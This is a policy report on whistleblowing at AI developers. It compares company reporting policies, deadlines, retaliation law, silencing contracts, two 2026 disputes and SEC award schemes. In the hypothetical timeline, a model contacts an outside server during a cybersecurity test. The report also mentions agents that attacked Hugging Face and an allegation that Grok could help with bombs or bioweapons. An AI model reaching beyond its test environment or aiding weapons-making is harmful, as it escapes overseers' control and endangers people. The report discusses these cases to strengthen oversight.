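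The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) also tries to grade quality. The institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, scored nine companies from 0 to 10 on 29 items, such as whether the policy promises an acknowledgement within seven days. It took most of the items from international standards and the EU directive, and added some specific to AI. It based the scores on public documents and the companies' survey answers, and gave a 0 on any item for which it had no information.

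| Company | Is the policy public? | Who receives reports | Numbers published | Index score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes | Managers, Compliance, HR, Legal, Security, or an anonymous line that Compliance runs | None | 5.4 |
| Anthropic | Only the part on its Responsible Scaling Policy | The Responsible Scaling Officer, or the president if the report concerns that officer (2025 version) | None regularly | 5.7 |
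| Google DeepMind | No, but Google's code of conduct describes its channels | Several recipients under Google's code | None | 5.6 |
| Meta | No, but its code of conduct has a summary | For AI risks, a planned protocol names a governance team, the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk | None | 4.7 |
| xAI | No | Not public | None | 1.0 |
| Microsoft | The institute cites it as a model of openness | Not covered by the index | Annual statistics | Not graded |

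**OpenAI** has the fullest public policy. Its 13-page *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) promises to acknowledge reports within two business days and give an update within 30 days. An earlier version drew criticism, for example in Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, because reports went through the legal team. Compliance now has the central role.

However, those deadlines appear in the part of the policy on misconduct, such as fraud or deliberate breaches of AI safety rules. Other concerns about AI safety follow a different route, where the company promises only to tell the reporter when the review is over. The review is meant to establish whether the right people are making the decision with enough information, and Compliance may conclude that they are. The policy says it is not a formal investigation. Such a review is a reasonable way to settle a scientific disagreement, but the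 safety engineer gets fewer commitments from the company than someone who reports a colleague for expenses fraud.

The policy also defines "good faith" as a reasonable belief, a stricter test than SB 53 sets for using the channel. But the reporter only has to believe that a safety concern needs more attention, not that it could cause a catastrophe. AIWI praises OpenAI for apparently letting all its staff use the anonymous line for SB 53 concerns, but notes that the policy does not mention monthly updates, quarterly reports to directors or the yearly notice. OpenAI may do these things without mentioning them in the policy.

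Anthropic published part of its whistleblowing policy in December 2025 and updated it in February 2026. The published part covers suspected breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's safety framework. A separate internal policy on lawbreaking and other misconduct is not public. According to AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025), anonymous reports go through an outside platform to the Responsible Scaling Officer. This officer understands the framework well, but is also a senior figure in the system that an employee may be criticising. The 2026 update added more ways to report and a route for informal questions, which may suit employees who aren't sure they have seen a breach.

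**Google DeepMind** has no public policy, but it scores almost as high as Anthropic because it described its system in the survey. Its staff and the public have to trust that description. AIWI mentions an evaluation of more than 70 companies in the Netherlands that ranked Google in the bottom three.

Meta says it is still developing its protocol for AI risks. The Chief AI Officer, who may have approved the model in question, would be among those who ultimately receive reports. xAI did not answer the 2026 survey, so its score comes from older answers. It had told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that it kept its policy private because the policy applied only to its own employees. But outsiders can't judge how well the policy protects those employees without reading it.

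Some of the index's scores are doubtful. OpenAI got 0 for anonymous two-way reporting, although according to its policy, Compliance can communicate with anonymous reporters through the anonymous line. The five groups of items appear to count equally, so full marks for this item would raise OpenAI's total from 5.4 to about 5.6, and the order of the top three companies means little. OpenAI also got full marks for having a separate channel for complaints about senior executives, but AIWI found no such process in the policy. The institute may have relied on OpenAI's survey answers. AIWI helped with the institute's research on these policies, so the two gradings are not fully independent.

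A low score can also mean that a company has disclosed little about its channel. Mistral scored 0.5, but it is a French company with far more than 50 workers, so the directive already requires it to have a channel. Outsiders can learn almost nothing about that channel, which is a fair criticism, but the score doesn't show that Mistral lacks one.

None of the AI developers in the index publishes regular figures on reports and their outcomes. By contrast, 54% of the 70 Dutch companies in a 2024 study cited by AIWI published statistics on whistleblowing cases. Some AI developers have resisted even the request for their policies. The Information reports that one unnamed company answered AIWI's campaign with a cease-and-desist letter. A legislature could require developers to publish their policies, since these contain procedures and contact details and few if any trade secrets.

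### One anonymous report, day by day

Suppose a large developer with offices in California and Ireland runs one reporting channel that meets the legal requirements in both places. A safety engineer in California sees a model contact an outside server during a cybersecurity test, and her manager tells her to drop the matter.

On day 0, the engineer files a report from her own laptop and receives a case number. She knows only three people watched the test, so she leaves out the time and the run number. The report may stall at once because nobody can find the right logs. OpenAI warns in its policy that it may be unable to investigate a report that is too vague.

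On day 2, a compliance officer reads the report and checks that nobody on the case has a conflict of interest. The officer has to decide whether the report describes a possible breach of the safety framework or a disagreement about how to run tests. If the officer mistakes a possible breach for a disagreement, the report goes back to the managers who made the decision it questions.

**On day 5,** the officer asks an expert from another team to look at the logs. The request could alert the evaluations team that somebody has complained. If the company routinely pulls logs for audits, one more request won't stand out.

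**On day 7**, the last day the directive allows, the officer acknowledges the report on the portal and asks which run it is about. The engineer is afraid to log in from work and doesn't see the question for two weeks.

**Day 21.** The engineer answers. Meanwhile the company has given the model a longer test with more computers. Neither law required it to wait.

The first monthly update required by SB 53 is due on day 30. Telling the engineer "We are still reviewing your concern" would probably be enough, as long as it is true and the update lists any action taken. The engineer receives a second update on day 60.

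**By about day 92,** the report and the company's response reach officers and directors in the quarterly package. If the engineer had filed just before a package went out, the officers and directors could have seen the report within days.

**By about day 98**, three months after the acknowledgement, the directive requires the company to tell the reporter what it has done or plans to do, and why. A plan is enough, so the outside connection could still be open.

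A company could meet all these deadlines and still respond far too slowly. The agents that attacked Hugging Face needed about two and a half days. The directive's timetable suits fraud or a breach of procurement rules, where the evidence is mostly on paper and a few more weeks may not matter. For AI, a law could add an urgent route for reports of danger from a test or model now running, requiring someone with the power to pause it to decide within a day or two whether to do so. False alarms would waste some computing time and annoy the people running the test. That seems acceptable, provided that the handler can reject obviously weak reports quickly.

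### Should employees have to report internally first?

A legislature can require employees to report internally first, encourage them to do so, or leave the choice to them. New York comes closest to requiring internal reporting, since it normally expects employees to make a good-faith effort to tell the employer before going to a public body. Article 7 of the EU directive tells member states to encourage internal reporting where the company can deal with the breach effectively and the person reporting sees no risk of retaliation. That person can still go straight to the authorities without losing protection. California leaves the choice to employees.

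The case for requiring an internal channel is that the company can usually act fastest. One of its engineers can close a network connection in minutes, while a regulator might need days to understand what the connection was for. Reporting internally also keeps details of unfixed flaws inside the company and clears up many misunderstandings. OpenAI similarly says that safety concerns are often best discussed in the normal course of work, because judging them takes a lot of context.

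But a duty to report internally first gives a dishonest manager a warning, and time to delete logs, rewrite the test plan or start building a case for dismissing the employee before any official asks a question. Exceptions for emergencies and cover-ups help only partly, since the employee must guess whether a court will later agree that one applied. The duty also lets the company's lawyers argue that the employee told the wrong person or reported the concern in the wrong way.

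Experience in finance suggests that requiring employees to report internally first is hardly necessary. AIWI cites figures from 2021 showing that about three-quarters of people who received whistleblower awards from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American financial regulator, had first raised the matter internally. The SEC did not require this, though its award rules favour it. AIWI expects the share in AI to be at least as high, because regulators know much less than the companies. This is a guess, but most people would presumably rather fix a problem with their colleagues than start an investigation of them.

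AIWI also reports that 95% of the retaliation cases the SEC has documented involved people who had first reported internally. This is a reason for caution, but it doesn't establish how much riskier internal reporting is. If three-quarters of all reporters start inside the company, they would make up about three-quarters of the retaliation cases even if reporting internally first made no difference to the risk. The remaining gap may be real, since a company can't punish a report it doesn't know about. It could also arise because the three-quarters figure covers people who won awards, while the 95% figure covers people who suffered retaliation.

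American law has sometimes made it hard for employees to tell whether it is safer to report first to their company or to a regulator. The Supreme Court held in *Digital Realty* (2018) that the anti-retaliation rules of the 2010 Dodd-Frank financial reform act protect only people who have reported to the SEC. An employee who told only the company, as most companies ask, could not use them. A law meant to encourage internal reports has to protect them at least as well as external ones.

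The directive's approach seems the best of the three for AI. Companies would normally still get the chance to fix problems quickly, but an employee's protection wouldn't depend on guessing whether a manager is honest. Companies would also have a reason to run a good channel, because employees could bypass one they distrust. OpenAI's policy already works this way. It strongly encourages internal reports but says that staff may go to an outside authority at any time without telling the company. An employee with an urgent concern can report to both on the same day, so that the company can start the repair and would gain much less by hiding the logs.

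## Protecting employees from retaliation and silencing contracts

Suppose the safety engineer reports the badly secured test environment to her manager and to California's Attorney General, and six weeks later the company dismisses her for poor performance. The law forbids retaliation, but she still has to persuade a court or an official that her report contributed to her dismissal. A company can also keep its staff quiet without punishing anyone if they have signed contracts that make them afraid to report.

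### The steps of a retaliation claim

American whistleblower laws differ in detail, but a claim usually goes through the same six steps.

1. The engineer shows that she made a protected disclosure. If the law doesn't cover her job, her subject or the person she told, she loses here, however bad the company's motives were.
2. She shows that someone who influenced the dismissal knew about the report. This is difficult if she reported anonymously. California's general whistleblower law, section 1102.5, helps by also covering an employer that merely believes an employee has reported or may report.
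3. She shows that the company harmed her. A dismissal is easy to prove, but a move to a duller project may not count.
4. She connects the harm to the report. Her evidence might be the timing, messages between managers, or good reviews that turned bad after she spoke up.
5. The company gives its own explanation, such as missed deadlines, and argues that it would have dismissed her anyway.
6. If she wins, the court decides what she gets, which may include her job, her lost pay and damages.

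### Who has to prove the motive

The company holds most of the evidence about why it dismissed someone, and few managers write down that they are punishing a whistleblower. The result of a retaliation case therefore often depends on how much each side has to prove.

Under SB 53, the engineer must show by a preponderance of the evidence (more likely than not) that her report was a "contributing factor" in the dismissal. The company must then prove by "clear and convincing evidence", a much higher standard, that it would have dismissed her for legitimate, independent reasons even if she had never reported. FindLaw reproduces the rule, which matches the one for section 1102.5.

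Suppose the engineer did miss two deadlines, but her manager also complained in an email that she had gone over his head. Under an older test that many American courts use in employment cases, she would have to prove that the deadlines were a pretext, and she could lose because she really did miss them. In California, the email would probably be enough to show that her report contributed to her dismissal. The company would then need strong proof that it would have dismissed her for the missed deadlines alone, and it would lose if the evidence on that point were evenly balanced. It could, for example, show that it had dismissed other engineers for the same thing.

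California courts disagreed about which test applied until the state's Supreme Court chose the more generous one in *Lawson v. PPG* (2022). Lipinsky (2022), who represents employees, recalls in *The profound potency of Labor Code section 1102.5(b)* having once been reluctant to take retaliation cases, partly because the burden of proof was unsettled. An unclear burden of proof can thus keep employees from filing claims because they can't find a lawyer.

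The U.S. Supreme Court dealt with a similar question in *Murray v. UBS* (2024), ruling unanimously that under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act an employee has to show that the report contributed to the dismissal, but not that the employer bore any ill will. Trevor Murray wrote research on mortgage-backed securities for the bank UBS and had to certify that it reflected his own views. He told his supervisor that traders were pressing him to slant it. UBS dismissed him soon afterwards, in 2012, and said it was cutting costs. A jury awarded him about $900,000, but an appeals court threw out the verdict because the jury had not been required to find "retaliatory intent". The Supreme Court reversed the appeals court's decision.

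This matters for AI companies because even a well-meaning manager may retaliate, for example by moving a worried engineer off the safety team because she seems unhappy there. Despite Murray's earlier victory, the appeals court ordered a new trial in 2025, thirteen years after his dismissal, because the judge had told jurors that a factor could contribute if it "tended to affect in any way" the decision.

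California also makes the first part of the employee's case easier when the employer retaliates quickly. Under SB 497, in force since 2024, action against an employee within 90 days of a report is presumed to be retaliation unless the employer rebuts the presumption. This would help the engineer, who lost her job after six weeks. Gitau and colleagues want Congress to add the same presumption to S. 1792, which already uses the contributing-factor test. An employer could still avoid the presumption by waiting until day 91, but the engineer could then rely on the ordinary rule, which is already fairly generous.

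### People who told only their company

The 2018 *Digital Realty* ruling denies Dodd-Frank's protection to people who told only their company. The case arose after a property company dismissed Paul Somers, a vice-president who had told senior managers about suspected breaches of securities law but had not yet told the SEC.

Somers could not gain protection by going to the SEC afterwards, because the report has to come before the retaliation. The ruling therefore favors companies that retaliate quickly, and it gives lawyers a reason to tell clients to contact the SEC before they tell their manager, or on the same day.

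Sarbanes-Oxley does protect internal reports, but its protections are weaker than Dodd-Frank's. An employee has only 180 days to complain to the Labor Department, compared with six years or more to sue under Dodd-Frank, and gets ordinary rather than double back pay. Sarbanes-Oxley also applies mainly to fraud at listed companies, so an engineer at a private AI developer who warns her manager about a dangerous model would usually have no claim under either act.

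California law and S. 1792 both avoid this gap, because they protect internal reports whether or not the employee has told a regulator.

### What a successful claim is worth

The main American remedies compare as follows.

| Law | Does an internal report alone count? | Lost pay | Civil penalty for retaliation | Time to bring a claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 and California's Labor Code | Yes | Damages for actual losses | Up to $10,000 per employee for each violation | Usually three years to sue |
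| Sarbanes-Oxley | Yes | Back pay with interest | None | 180 days |
| Dodd-Frank | No | Double back pay with interest | No fixed sum, but the SEC can bring its own case | Six years, or three from discovering the key facts, up to a limit of ten |
| S. 1792 (a bill) | Yes | Double back pay with interest | None | Same as Dodd-Frank |

California's $10,000 penalty for retaliation goes to the employee, according to the law firm Liebert Cassidy Whitmore. A large frontier developer takes in that much in about ten minutes or less. Only the Attorney General can seek SB 53's penalties of up to $1 million, as Greenberg Traurig notes. A developer can therefore face a penalty 100 times as large for failing to publish a required safety document as for dismissing the employee who reveals the failure.

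The Institute for Law & AI thinks private lawsuits could deter companies better. An employee who sues can recover damages and legal fees, and in some California cases a jury can add punitive damages based partly on the employer's wealth. But a lawsuit may take years, and the employee may lose.

For many people the most useful remedy in SB 53 is a temporary injunction, a court order that applies while the case continues. The employee needs to show only reasonable cause to believe that the company broke the law. The court must also consider whether the company's conduct would scare other covered employees. An appeal does not suspend the order. With an injunction, the engineer might keep her job, and her shares might continue to vest, so she would go on earning the right to keep them.

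An early injunction would be especially valuable to staff on work visas. They usually have up to 60 days after losing a job to find another sponsor, change status or leave the country, so an award three years later would come too late. S. 1792 does not provide for such an injunction or mention immigration status. Gitau and colleagues propose adding both an injunction and a temporary right to stay and work while a complaint is pending.

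S. 1792 would give the engineer her job back, double back pay and compensation for other losses, including legal costs. Whether this is enough depends largely on whether it covers her shares. Gitau and colleagues cite self-reported figures that put median pay for engineers at Anthropic at about $557,000 a year, of which 44% to 57% is equity. The bill doesn't specify whether back pay includes equity, and courts have not settled the question. In *Shah v. Skillz*, a California court held that stock options are not wages.

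An engineer might earn $560,000 a year, half in cash and half in shares. If she loses her job with two years of shares still to vest and takes a year to find another job, she loses $280,000 in salary, plus shares that were worth $560,000 when the company granted them. If the court counts only her salary, double back pay gives her $560,000 for a loss of $840,000. If the shares have since tripled in value, her loss is nearly $2 million and the award covers less than a third of it. Shares from a new employer would reduce the loss, but she can't count on them when she decides whether to report.

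Gitau and colleagues would name equity in the bill. They would also let the Labor Department fine a company up to 1% of its worldwide annual revenue for each violation, and make deliberate retaliation a crime punishable by up to a year in prison, or up to five if the report concerned a substantial danger. They expect few prosecutions and rely on the threat to deter retaliation. The change on equity seems the most urgent, since it places no burden on an honest employer and removes doubt about whether equity is covered, which matters most to senior staff. A fine linked to revenue would make retaliation more expensive than California's $10,000 penalty does. The criminal penalty would be harder to use, because a prosecutor would have to prove intent to retaliate. Under *Murray*, employees bringing Sarbanes-Oxley claims don't have to prove that intent.

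### OpenAI's exit agreements

A *silencing contract* is a confidentiality, non-disparagement or severance agreement that deters an employee from reporting concerns. The best-known examples in AI are the agreements OpenAI gave departing staff until 2024.

According to Sayidali and colleagues, when the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI, he stood to lose nearly $2 million in vested equity unless he signed a lifelong promise not to disparage the company. He had already earned this equity as part of his pay. He refused to sign.

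In May 2024 the news site Vox revealed that OpenAI's exit papers threatened departing employees with the loss of their vested equity if they did not sign a non-disparagement agreement. Sam Altman, the chief executive, said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, and that he was embarrassed and had not known about the provision. The company then removed non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers and released most former employees from the clauses they had already signed. Even if OpenAI never carried out the threat, it could have kept people quiet, because employees deciding whether to sign could not have known that the company would back down.

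The agreements could also affect reports to the government. That summer, whistleblowers wrote to the chair of the SEC about OpenAI's contracts. According to Luskin's summary, the letter alleged that the contracts made no exception for reporting securities violations to the SEC, required employees to get approval before disclosing information to federal authorities, and made workers give up whistleblower awards. OpenAI says it has since corrected the agreements. Senator Chuck Grassley also wrote to Altman about them, according to his office.

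Kokotajlo wanted the freedom to criticise OpenAI in public, which American whistleblower laws mostly don't protect. The letter to the SEC had a firmer legal basis because the SEC already had a rule against contracts that hinder reporting to the agency.

### Rules against silencing contracts

SEC Rule 21F-17, adopted in 2011, forbids anyone to impede a person from communicating with the SEC about a possible breach of securities law, including by enforcing or threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. The SEC doesn't have to find an employee whom the agreement silenced. In its first case under the rule, in 2015, it fined the engineering company KBR $130,000 even though it knew of nobody whom KBR had stopped from reporting. KBR had made witnesses in internal investigations sign a statement that they could face discipline if they discussed the matter without the legal department's approval.

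SEC Rule 21F-17 applies to private companies too. In 2023 Monolith Resources, a privately held energy company, paid $225,000 because its separation agreements required departing staff to give up whistleblower awards. But the rule protects only communication with the SEC about possible securities violations. An engineer could use it if her company had misled investors about a model's safety, but not if she only thought the model was dangerous.

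SB 53 bars a frontier developer from making a contract that "prevents" a covered employee from making a protected disclosure, including one under section 1102.5. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* criticises the ban as narrow because it mentions only covered employees. The word "prevents" is also weaker than the SEC's wording. If a contract required staff to notify the legal department before contacting an agency, the company could argue that it had only delayed their reports, not prevented them.

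Under S. 1792, employees can't waive their rights by contract. Gitau and colleagues point out that this helps someone who has already reported and whose employer tries to enforce an agreement, but does little for the larger number who read the agreement, believe it and say nothing. They suggest a ban modelled on Rule 21F-17, covering any agreement that staff could reasonably understand as restricting a protected report. A legislature could go further and require every confidentiality agreement to state that the employee may report to the authorities without telling the company.

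#### Trade secrets

Employees' reports about AI models often contain trade secrets, such as test results or how a company trains its models. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 gives people immunity under federal and state trade-secret law if they disclose a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The immunity also covers secrets disclosed in a court filing made under seal. An employer that doesn't mention the immunity in its confidentiality agreements can't collect extra damages or legal fees from an employee it later sues for taking secrets.

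The immunity covers reports of suspected lawbreaking, so a report of a lawful danger may fall outside it. It doesn't cover disclosure to the press, and it is no defence to a charge of breaking into a computer to get the information. An employee may also have to prove in court that he met its conditions. In *Unum v. Loftus* (2016), an insurance company's employee took boxes of documents and gave them to his lawyer. The judge refused to dismiss the company's lawsuit at the start because it was not yet clear what he had taken or how he planned to use it. An engineer is therefore safer reporting which test logs exist and where they are than copying all of them. For AI, Congress could extend the immunity to any report that a whistleblower law protects, including reports of danger.

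#### Forced arbitration

Many American employers make new staff agree to take disputes to a private arbitrator instead of a court. Arbitration can be quicker and cheaper, but it has no jury and usually no public record, so colleagues and regulators may never learn that a company punished someone for reporting a safety concern.

S. 1792 would stop employers from enforcing arbitration agreements against AI whistleblowers, as federal law already does for claims under Sarbanes-Oxley. States can't easily do the same, because the Federal Arbitration Act overrides most state limits on arbitration. In 2023 a federal appeals court blocked a California law that would have barred employers from requiring workers to sign these agreements.

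A recent SpaceX case shows that the subject of a complaint can affect whether a fired employee gets to court. Eight former employees say that the company fired them for complaining about Elon Musk's sexually charged social media posts. In November 2026 a federal appeals court let them take their claims to court (Law360, *9th Circ. Says SpaceX Firing Fight Can Stay Out Of Arbitration*), by a vote of 2–1 (Holland 2026, *Sexual harassment claims can trump SpaceX’s arbitration clauses*). A 2022 federal law exempts disputes over sexual harassment from forced arbitration. No general exemption covers disputes over AI safety, so an engineer fired for warning about a model may have to argue her case in private arbitration.

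### Two disputes of 2026

#### Ryan Beiermeister and OpenAI

In early January 2026 OpenAI dismissed Ryan Beiermeister, a senior safety executive who had opposed its plan to allow erotica in ChatGPT. It told her the reason was sexual discrimination against a male colleague. She called the allegation "absolutely false", The Currency reported in *OpenAI executive who opposed adult mode fired for sexual discrimination*. OpenAI said her departure "was not related to any issue she raised", according to Landymore in *OpenAI fires safety exec opposed adult mode*.

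Sayidali and colleagues, who want stronger protections, say that the dismissal came within weeks of her objections and that she had also raised child-safety concerns. Writing in August, they gave the two conflicting accounts but mentioned no lawsuit or ruling. OpenAI had another dispute of this kind in October 2026, when it dismissed three safety researchers for a "breach of trust", as ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports.

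The timing proves little by itself, because a real complaint of discrimination could have arrived in the same weeks. Someone trying to establish the motive would want to know when the colleague complained, whether whoever decided to dismiss Beiermeister had also argued with her about erotica, and how OpenAI had treated others accused of similar conduct. All of this is in the company's files. Under California's rule, OpenAI would have to produce convincing proof from those files, but only after Beiermeister had shown that her objections contributed to her dismissal.

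Her claim might fail before that point, because Section 1102.5 protects reports of lawbreaking, and opposing a legal product does not count as one. Her child-safety concerns might qualify if she reasonably believed that the launch would break a law.

#### Devin Kim and xAI

Devin Kim, a former engineer at xAI, sued the company and its owner, SpaceX, in a California court on 9 June 2026. He led the development of internal research tools before he moved to the safety team. *Complaint Kim v. xAI and SpaceX* (2026), written by his lawyers at Sanford Heisler Sharp McKnight, presents only his side.

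Kim says that from December 2024 he repeatedly warned managers that xAI's chatbot, Grok, could help people make bombs or biological weapons, and later that it discriminated between racial groups. He alleges that his supervisor, xAI co-founder Jimmy Ba, called AI safety "useless" and said that "AI will kill us all anyway". In August 2025 Kim sent the legal department a report on discrimination. He updated Musk on his findings on Friday, 12 September, and planned to present the work to the company's leaders the following week. Ba dismissed him on Monday evening, saying that the project was "not working out".

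According to the complaint, xAI's safety adviser, Dan Hendrycks, joined the meeting by phone and objected. Hendrycks allegedly told Kim later that night that Ba had kept changing the reason for the dismissal. Kim also claims that xAI dismissed him partly to stop his shares from vesting. He is seeking damages for lost pay and benefits, punitive damages and legal fees.

xAI and SpaceX did not immediately respond to Reuters, whose report appears in Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026). News outlets do not appear to have reported a reply from the companies or a ruling since.

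If the allegations are true, Kim has better evidence of motive than most employees. He was dismissed only three days after the update to Musk, well within California's 90 days, and courts often treat shifting explanations as a sign that an employer is hiding the real reason. He also has a witness in Hendrycks, but Hendrycks leads the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that named Kim as its president shortly before he sued, and xAI's lawyers would surely mention this to a jury. They could also point out that Kim had been complaining for nine months before his dismissal, and that Ba may simply have thought the project was poor.

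As in Beiermeister's case, a court might never reach the question of motive. xAI dismissed Kim two weeks before California's governor signed SB 53, so he has to rely on the older law and show that he reasonably believed he was reporting illegal conduct. One statute he cites forbids teaching someone to make weapons while knowing that the person intends to use them for violence, and a court may doubt that this applies to a chatbot. His claim about racial discrimination relies partly on a provision that sets out California's policy on AI. SB 53 now gives staff clearer duties to cite, but someone with Kim's concerns about bias would still struggle to fit those concerns into its definition of catastrophic risk.

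### Poor performers and leaks

The 90-day presumption can tempt an engineer who expects to lose her job to file a safety report so that she is harder to dismiss, as employers worry. But a company can rebut the presumption by showing that it had recorded problems with her work before she reported, and her report must still reflect a reasonable belief. Under SB 53, a temporary injunction also does not stop a developer from disciplining or dismissing someone for unrelated conduct.

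The law firm Fisher Phillips objected in *Governor Brown Signs Bill to Significantly Alter California Retaliation Law* that an earlier California law dramatically lowered the burden of proof by letting employees get injunctions on a showing of reasonable cause, the test that SB 53 now uses. The concern is reasonable, since a judge could order an AI developer to keep employing someone it distrusts before anyone has heard the full evidence. If the job involves access to model weights, the judge could perhaps order the company to continue the employee's pay and vesting while the employee stays away from its systems.

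Under the high standard of proof, an honest employer will also sometimes lose. A young company that rarely writes performance reviews may have dismissed an engineer for good reasons and be unable to prove it. It can reduce this risk by keeping records and asking someone outside the engineer's management line to review any dismissal that follows a report. The review would delay some dismissals by a few days. Under a weaker standard, the employee would have to prove her manager's motive using documents that the company holds.

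The American laws protect reports only to particular recipients, and trade-secret immunity applies only to confidential disclosures. They don't protect an employee who posts a model's weights online or sends details of an unfixed flaw to a newspaper, and the company can dismiss and sue that person. A ban on silencing contracts can still allow confidentiality agreements that forbid staff to talk to competitors, journalists and the public, as long as staff remain free to talk to the authorities.

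## Paying for reports and crediting companies that listen

Legal protection can at best put the safety engineer back where she was before she reported. Some regulators also pay people whose reports lead to a penalty, and reduce the penalties of companies that find a problem themselves and disclose it early. Neither SB 53 nor S. 1792 offers awards, so an employee of an AI developer who relies on them risks a loss and can at most recover it.

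### Why people report

Awards make sense only if money affects the decision to report. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies*, by Ethan Beri and Mauricio Baker, looks for evidence on this. The 30 cases are a random sample from lists of notable whistleblowers on Wikipedia and at the Government Accountability Project, an American group that works with whistleblowers. They date from 1978 to 2020 and come from 15 industries, and almost three-quarters are American. The researchers usually spent 90 minutes to three hours per case on interviews, news reports and academic work, and recorded up to 58 facts about each. Many of their results are ranges, where the lower figure includes only clear cases and the higher one also includes cases where the evidence was missing.

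At least 87% of the 30 whistleblowers seemed to have moral reasons for reporting, often alongside others. At least a third had a grudge. Money was a motive in 27% of cases, but it could have been the sole motive only for Harry Markopolos, who reported Bernard Madoff's Ponzi scheme. The low figure for money doesn't show that awards are ineffective, because only four of the 30 used a procedure that could have paid them.

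The whistleblowers also had reasons to keep quiet. Between 43% and 83% feared retaliation, and 57–67% suffered it. Employers unfairly dismissed 20–30%, and at least four people received death threats. In addition, 47–77% faced social pressure, and 40–83% doubted that anyone would act on what they said. An award might make up for a lost career, but it won't persuade someone who expects the regulator to ignore her.

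Half of the whistleblowers first reported to someone inside their organisation and half to someone outside. By their last report, at least 83% had gone outside. Beri and Baker note that an earlier study, which did not select famous cases, found the same shift. People probably try someone more independent when the first recipient does nothing.

The sample has serious biases, which Beri and Baker acknowledge. It contains only people whose reports succeeded, so nobody can compare them with people whose reports failed or who said nothing. It also contains only well-known cases. A concern that a manager quickly fixed would not have made either list, so the sample exaggerates the shift to outsiders. The retaliation rate is probably overstated too, because a dismissal is more newsworthy than a quiet correction. Only 13% of these whistleblowers sought anonymity, presumably because anonymous whistleblowers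 rarely become well known.

The finding on moral motives has better support. Beri and Baker cite a study of drug-industry whistleblowers whose top three motives were integrity, justice and altruism, even though they had filed lawsuits that could pay them a share of the proceeds. Chicago Booth's *Whistle-Blowers Act out of a Sense of Morality* describes an analysis of survey answers from more than 42,000 U.S. government employees, in which moral concerns mattered more to whistleblowing than fear of reprisal or satisfaction with rewards. But those rewards were the ordinary ones of the job, not payments for reporting, and people who choose government work may care less about money than most.

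If people report mainly for moral reasons, paying them could backfire. Payment can make a moral act feel like a transaction, and some people then lose interest in it, an effect psychologists call *crowding out*. Feldman and Lobel (2010), in *The incentives matrix*, tested this with a series of experimental surveys of more than 2,000 employees, comparing rewards with protection, a legal duty to report, and liability. In some cases, offering a reward reduced reporting. *Hijacking the Moral Imperative* describes another experiment in which financial incentives discouraged reporting in certain contexts. These results are a reason for caution, but people answering questions about an imaginary employer have nothing at stake, and a real employee with a mortgage may think about money differently. Beri and Baker cite a review of the experiments, which found that rewards generally increase reporting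 and that the evidence on crowding out is mixed.

Staff at AI developers differ from both groups. Many who work on safety chose the job because the risks worried them, and they might find a bounty insulting. They also have unusually large sums to lose. A regulator could make the offer less insulting by presenting the payment as compensation for putting their careers at risk, which would be accurate for most of them. The money may matter more to an infrastructure engineer who has no strong views on AI safety.

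### How the SEC pays awards

The SEC has run a whistleblower award programme since 2011. Its *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) sets out most of the programme's rules. A successful claim goes through five steps.

1. Someone voluntarily gives the SEC original information, meaning something they know or have worked out themselves. They have to do this before the SEC asks them about the subject.
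2. The information helps the SEC to win a case in which the sanctions come to more than $1 million.
3. The SEC posts a notice of the case, and the whistleblower applies for an award.
4. The SEC sets the award at between 10% and 30% of the money collected. If even the maximum would probably not exceed $5 million, and the whistleblower has done nothing wrong, the SEC presumes that it should pay the full 30%.
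5. The SEC pays from a fund made up of sanctions on lawbreakers.

The SEC raises the percentage if the information was especially important or the whistleblower helped investigators understand it, and lowers it if the whistleblower waited too long or took part in the misconduct. In the fiscal year that ended in September 2025, it reduced eight awards for delay and four for involvement. That year it also paid nothing to one whistleblower who had saved its staff a great deal of time on a complicated case, because it had not yet collected any money.

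Two of the rules encourage people to tell their company as well. The SEC may increase the award of someone who used the internal channel. Under its 120-day rule, the SEC also treats someone who reports internally and then comes to it within that time as if they had told it on the day they told the company. Suppose an engineer reports to her company's compliance office on 1 March, and a colleague takes the same facts to the SEC on 10 April. If the engineer writes to the SEC by 29 June, she still counts as the first. Without the rule, she could lose the award by telling the company first.

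A similar rule would suit AI. The EU directive gives companies roughly 98 days to tell an employee what they have done about her report, so she could wait for the answer and still have three weeks to decide whether to go to the regulator. But this kind of rule protects only her claim to an award. Under *Digital Realty*, Dodd-Frank would not protect her if her employer dismissed her while she waited.

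The programme's payments vary a great deal from year to year.

| Fiscal year | Awards to individuals | Total paid, at least | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 47 | $255 million | $5.4 million |
| 2025 | 48 | $60 million | $1.3 million |
| 2026 | 65 | $158 million | $2.4 million |

The first row comes from the SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2024* (2024) and the last from Smoak's *SEC Issues Annual Whistleblower Report for 2026* (2026). Smoak, whose law firm represents whistleblowers, thinks the SEC has become stingier than when it made its largest awards, despite the recovery in 2026. The programme has now awarded more than $2.4 billion, including the $2.2 billion that the National Law Review gives as the total up to 2024.

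These totals depend heavily on a few very large cases, and the money available for awards depends on how hard the SEC pursues companies. According to the SEC (2026), its cases in the 2026 fiscal year led to orders for $1.095 billion, of which only $343 million was civil penalties. Most of the rest was profit that the defendants had to give up. Awards are a share of both the penalties and the profit. Someone who breaks an AI safety rule may have made no identifiable profit from it, which would leave only the penalty to share.

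Few people who send tips to the SEC receive an award. The SEC received about 27,000 tips in 2025, some 12,000 of them from two people. It made 48 awards that year, or roughly one for every 300 of the remaining tips. The comparison is rough, because the awards were for tips from earlier years and most tips don't come from insiders with documents. Still, employees can't count on an award to cover what they might lose by reporting.

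### Do awards produce better reports?

Counting tips can't show whether awards work, because nobody knows how many the SEC would receive without awards. In *Cash-for-information whistleblower programs*, Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2021) used a better test, the False Claims Act. This American law lets a private person sue a company on the government's behalf for defrauding it, and keep 15% to 30% of the money recovered. The Justice Department investigates each lawsuit in secret and decides whether to take part.

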